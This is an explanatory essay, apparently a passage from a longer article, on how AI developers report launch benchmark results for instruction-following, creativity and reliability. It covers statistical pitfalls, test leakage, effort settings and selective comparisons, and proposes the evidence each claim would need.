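OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5, which it said followed instructions "more reliably than any of its predecessors". Here are scores from the two launches, with o3-mini as the judge for MultiChallenge:

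| Model | Internal test, hard prompts | MultiChallenge | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 46.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 54.0% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 50.2% | 98.7% |
| o3 | 47.4% | 60.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.8% | 62.3% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.0% | 69.6% | 99.0% |

GPT-5's scores on the internal test and MultiChallenge support OpenAI's claim. COLLIE adds almost no evidence, because o3-mini had already scored 98.7% on it. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on the internal test but seven points lower on MultiChallenge.

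The test results differ even more for o3 and GPT-4.1. o3 leads by 33 points on COLLIE but trails by 2 points on the internal test. Developers' everyday instructions and COLLIE's puzzles apparently require different skills, so a company could make either model look better at instruction-following by choosing which test to report.

Creativity had no comparable tests. In the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI promised to carry over the creativity, writing quality and humour that developers said they liked in GPT-4.5, so the evidence was customer feedback. The GPT-5 post for developers has tables for coding, instructions, tool use and factual errors, but none for writing. In its main launch post, OpenAI illustrated GPT-5's better writing with a poem by GPT-5 next to one by GPT-4o. Readers can't tell how many poems OpenAI looked at before choosing these two.

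### Launches in late 2026

The results table in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, covers computer use, professional work, coding, science, cybersecurity and several other areas, but it has no row for instruction-following or creative writing.

OpenAI still claimed that Astra was better at "making the right call" when instructions leave room for interpretation, asked questions when the answer could change the outcome, and kept track of the original request when the user added to it. It gave examples of everyday tasks to show how Astra handles missing information. These examples don't show how often Astra behaves this well or how often it asks unnecessary questions. Paired prompts could measure both.

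One published measure of reliability is an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. Lower is better. The benchmark seems to count false statements by the model about its own abilities, such as offering to send an email when it has no way to do so, although most readers would probably assume it counts false statements about the world. The announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do, which roughly matches the ratio between the two scores.

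Developers publish further results in system cards, long documents that mainly cover safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported an error. The card also covers one part of instruction-following: Astra resisted 99.99% of the time when users tried to override higher-priority instructions. That result is useful to developers worried about users tampering with a chatbot, but it doesn't show how well Astra handles a nuanced request when nobody is trying to override its instructions.

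Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 14 tests, none of them for instruction-following, creative writing or hallucination. On one of the 14, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, whether Fable 5.2 does better than Claude Opus 5.5 depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 has a higher rubric score, 66.1% to 61.2%, but a slightly lower chess-style rating, 1785 to 1800.

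Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly. (Mythos is Fable with fewer safeguards.) Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) notes that customers' testimonials also praised how well the model understands what users intend. Testimonials can reveal strengths that no benchmark covers, but the developer decides which ones to publish.

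The honesty section of the two models' system card reports a weakness related to creativity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 for research. The model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and Anthropic called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This finding concerns the model's judgement of ideas, which is only part of having good ones, but a researcher who read only the product page would not learn of it.

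Anthropic also included tests of factual accuracy in an earlier system card, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, gives results for questions in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1% of them wrongly, the lowest error rate among the models tested, and said it was unsure about 55.2%. If it got the rest right, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Other launches that autumn emphasized professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better professional outputs, coding and computer use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' templates more closely. This claim is about instruction-following, but the score reported next to it comes from Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of multistep professional work.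 A model could improve on that test without following templates any better.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence, while *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) emphasises complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *Gemini 4 正式发布，我们终于有了一个写作强于代码的前沿模型* (2026), calls Argon a leading model that writes better than it codes in its title. But the biggest leads the article mentions are in financial analysis and legal work, followed by very long inputs, and none of these shows that a model writes good stories.

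### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose an old model follows every instruction on 240 of 300 prompts (80%) and a new one on 249 (83%). The 300 prompts are a sample of all those the tester could have used, and another 300 would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next. For a share *p* of *n* prompts it is:

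√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the old model and 2.2 for the new one. If each model had answered a separate set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.3² + 2.2²), or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anything from −3.2 to 9.2 points, and the new model might be worse. With these percentages, it would take about 1,300 prompts per model for the interval to exclude zero.

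Usually both models answer the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Prompts that both models pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so the tester looks only at those where the results differ. Here are two ways in which the scores could be 80% and 83%:

| | Few differences | Many differences |
|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 237 | 210 |
| Only the new model passes | 12 | 39 |
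| Only the old model passes | 3 | 30 |
| Both models fail | 48 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.5 to 5.5 points | −2.4 to 8.4 points |

If the models were equally good, each prompt on which they differ would be like a coin toss. In the first case, the new model wins on 12 of the 15 prompts. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only 3.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement. In the second case, it wins on 39 of 69, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A reader who knows only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so developers should publish the interval for the difference or the result on each prompt.

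Repeated runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from the model's inconsistency. Suppose the old model always passes 60% of the prompts and passes each of the others half the time, which also averages 80%. With one run the standard error is 2.3 points, and with ten runs it is 1.5. Even a thousand runs wouldn't bring it below 1.4, because the tester still has only 300 prompts. A tester who treated ten runs as 3,000 separate prompts would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points, about half the correct figure.

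By these formulas, OpenAI would need about 5,400 prompts to distinguish GPT-5 mini's 1.8-point lead over GPT-5 on its internal test from chance, if we ignore that both models answer the same prompts. It would need only about 70 for GPT-5's 16.6-point lead over o3. On COLLIE, GPT-5 leads o3 by 0.6 points, but the margin of error would be 0.7 points even if OpenAI used all 2,080 tasks.

Running many tests makes a lucky result more likely. Google's launch table for Gemini 4 Argon had 18 tests, and Argon came first in 13, according to 爱范儿. If a new model and its rival were equally good, the new one would still have a 37% chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one of 18 unrelated tests. Luck could easily explain a single first place that a company puts in a headline, though it doesn't plausibly explain Argon's 13.

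A developer can avoid this problem by naming the main test for each claim in advance and using a stricter threshold. With one test for each of the three qualities, a common rule is to divide the usual 5% threshold by three and accept a result only if chance would produce it less than 1.7% of the time. The split of 12 to 3 would not meet that threshold.

Highlighting one test result can mislead readers about how broadly a model has improved, even when the gain is far too large to be chance. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 scored 58.2%. OpenAI highlighted GPT-5's telecom score, but its full table showed GPT-5 less than a point ahead of o3 on the retail part and about two points behind on the airline part.

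### Errors that more prompts don't fix

A model may have memorised the answers to test items that leaked into its training data. In the example of 300 prompts, suppose 45 had leaked, and the new model passed all of them but only 80% of the other 255. It would pass 249 in total, or 83%, so leakage alone could produce the whole improvement from 80%. The statistical tests above would not detect this.

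OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, but said it believed the results were still representative. A tester who knows which problems a model has seen can score them separately. Otherwise, the best remedy is to write new ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worried that its test of exploiting software flaws used flaws already public, so it built another from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old test and 39% on the new one, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The scores may have fallen because the new test is harder, since some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, but Astra's large lead on it can't come from memorising the old test.

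Many current models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. In the GPT-6 Astra table, OpenAI reports the highest score at any of these effort levels, so someone who uses the default setting may get worse results. The highest of several scores is also partly luck, as it is when a developer publishes only its best Arena rating.

A higher effort setting doesn't always improve a model's score. The list of changes to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 corrects the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 mostly uses each model's highest available effort, but on one coding test it compares Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" with Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". Both settings are labelled, so a careful reader can see that the comparison isn't like for like.

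Limits on a test can have the same effect. OpenAI explains in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra* that a limit of 300 turns held Sol to 5.5% on the new test of software flaws, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Developers also make mistakes. OpenAI launched Astra with a score of 63.4% on a test of help for health professionals, then changed the figure in the system card to 64.7% after fixing a misconfiguration. The correction of 1.3 points is nearly half of Astra's original 2.9-point lead over Sol.

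The choice of comparison model affects how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 emphasised its gains over GPT-4o, but the older GPT-4.5 matched or beat GPT-4.1 on every instruction-following score in the same post. OpenAI had a fair reason to promote GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper to use, but customers who already had GPT-4.5 had no reason to expect better instruction-following. The comparison also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI said the latest version in ChatGPT already had many of GPT-4.1's improvements.

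A new model can also look good because the previous one got worse. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 7.3% of GPT-5's responses had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate is 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's. A launch table should compare the new model with the best earlier model as well as the most recent one.

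**Tests built from an old model's failures.** The conversations behind Astra's factuality result came from users of earlier models who had reported an error. This makes the test hard, as OpenAI intended, but it also puts the earlier models at a disadvantage. A new model that makes as many mistakes, but on different questions, will still do better on a collection of the old model's mistakes. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent normal use. It also says that earlier models' lower scores are to be expected on a set of prompts designed to make them break their safety rules. To remove the new model's advantage, a tester would have to add conversations in which it failed, or draw a random sample of all conversations.

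Keeping a test private protects it from leaking, and OpenAI's internal instruction test probably matches what developers want better than a public test of palindromes does. But outsiders can't see whether the prompts are fair, whether the grader makes mistakes or whether the company trained the model on similar prompts. A company could keep most of the test private and still publish the number of prompts, a random sample of them, the model's responses to that sample and how often the grader agrees with people.

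### What would support each claim

Claims that a model has become more reliable, more creative or better at following instructions each need their own evidence. For all three, the developer should test the exact version and settings that customers will get, compare it with the previous model and the best earlier one on the same new prompts, and choose the main measure before seeing the results.

A developer needs repeated runs to support a claim that a new model is "more reliable." The developer could give the old and new models several hundred realistic tasks, run each task at least five times, and report both the average success rate and pass^5. Some runs should use reworded requests and broken tools. For factual questions, the developer should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with the model's calibration. If the model has become more reliable in only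 one respect, such as making fewer false claims about its own abilities, the developer should name that respect in the announcement.

To support a claim that a new model is more creative, a developer should have human readers with experience of the kind of writing compare stories by the old and new models without knowing which is which. A separate grader should count the different ideas in each model's twenty responses to the same request. The developer should leave out responses that break the request's basic requirements, report how many there were, and repeat the test with prompts that ask for something unusual. For a claim about creative research, it should publish finished results that experts have checked.

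To support a claim that a model is "better at following nuanced instructions", a developer should test it on prompts at several levels of difficulty and report a separate score for each level. Programs can check whether responses meet word limits and format requirements, preferably of types the model wasn't trained on. Grading how responses handle conditional instructions, conflicting instructions and unstated wishes requires rubrics, and people should check a sample of the judge model's verdicts. The test should also score how well each response answers the underlying request.

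A large developer could do all of this. A test with 300 prompts, two models and five runs needs 3,000 responses, and the expensive part is paying people to read stories and check the graders.

### What outside evaluators can check

Anyone with access to a model's programming interface (API) can run most of these tests without the developer's help. OpenAI encouraged this in 2023 by releasing its testing software, OpenAI Evals, with GPT-4. Outside testers can also study qualities that launch tables omit, as Ai2 does with IFBench and Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience.

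To check a claimed improvement, outsiders need the old model as well as the new one, but developers withdraw old models. OpenAI promised to support the first version of GPT-4 for only three months, and when it released GPT-4.1 it gave developers three months' notice that it would turn off GPT-4.5. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can compare it with its successor on new prompts. Old scores are a poor substitute because developers change their tests. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with those in the latest one. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a web page where OpenAI said it would regularly publish hallucination rates and other safety results. The page makes these results easier to find but doesn't let outsiders check them.

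It can even be unclear which model answered. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable, a weaker Claude model may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, shows how much this can affect scores. Fable 5.1 scored 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, but 79% when Vals AI counted every task that had needed another model's help as a failure. On a test of analysing software, where other models had helped with 74% of the tasks, the score fell from 23% to 11%. The higher scores reflect what customers get from the service, while the lower ones are closer to what Fable does alone, although it might have completed some of the tasks that the filters blocked.

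Evaluators also have to send their prompts to the developer's servers, which is a problem for private tests. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from Fable models for 30 days by default, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts from Claude Fable 5 for this reason. A developer that wants independent support for its claims could exempt evaluators from data retention and keep its old models available to them.

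Outsiders still can't inspect the training data for leaked test items or repeat a test whose prompts they don't have. They may also be testing a slightly different product from the one the public uses, since OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's output can differ slightly from that of the models it evaluates. On these points, they depend on what the developer publishes or the access it chooses to give them.
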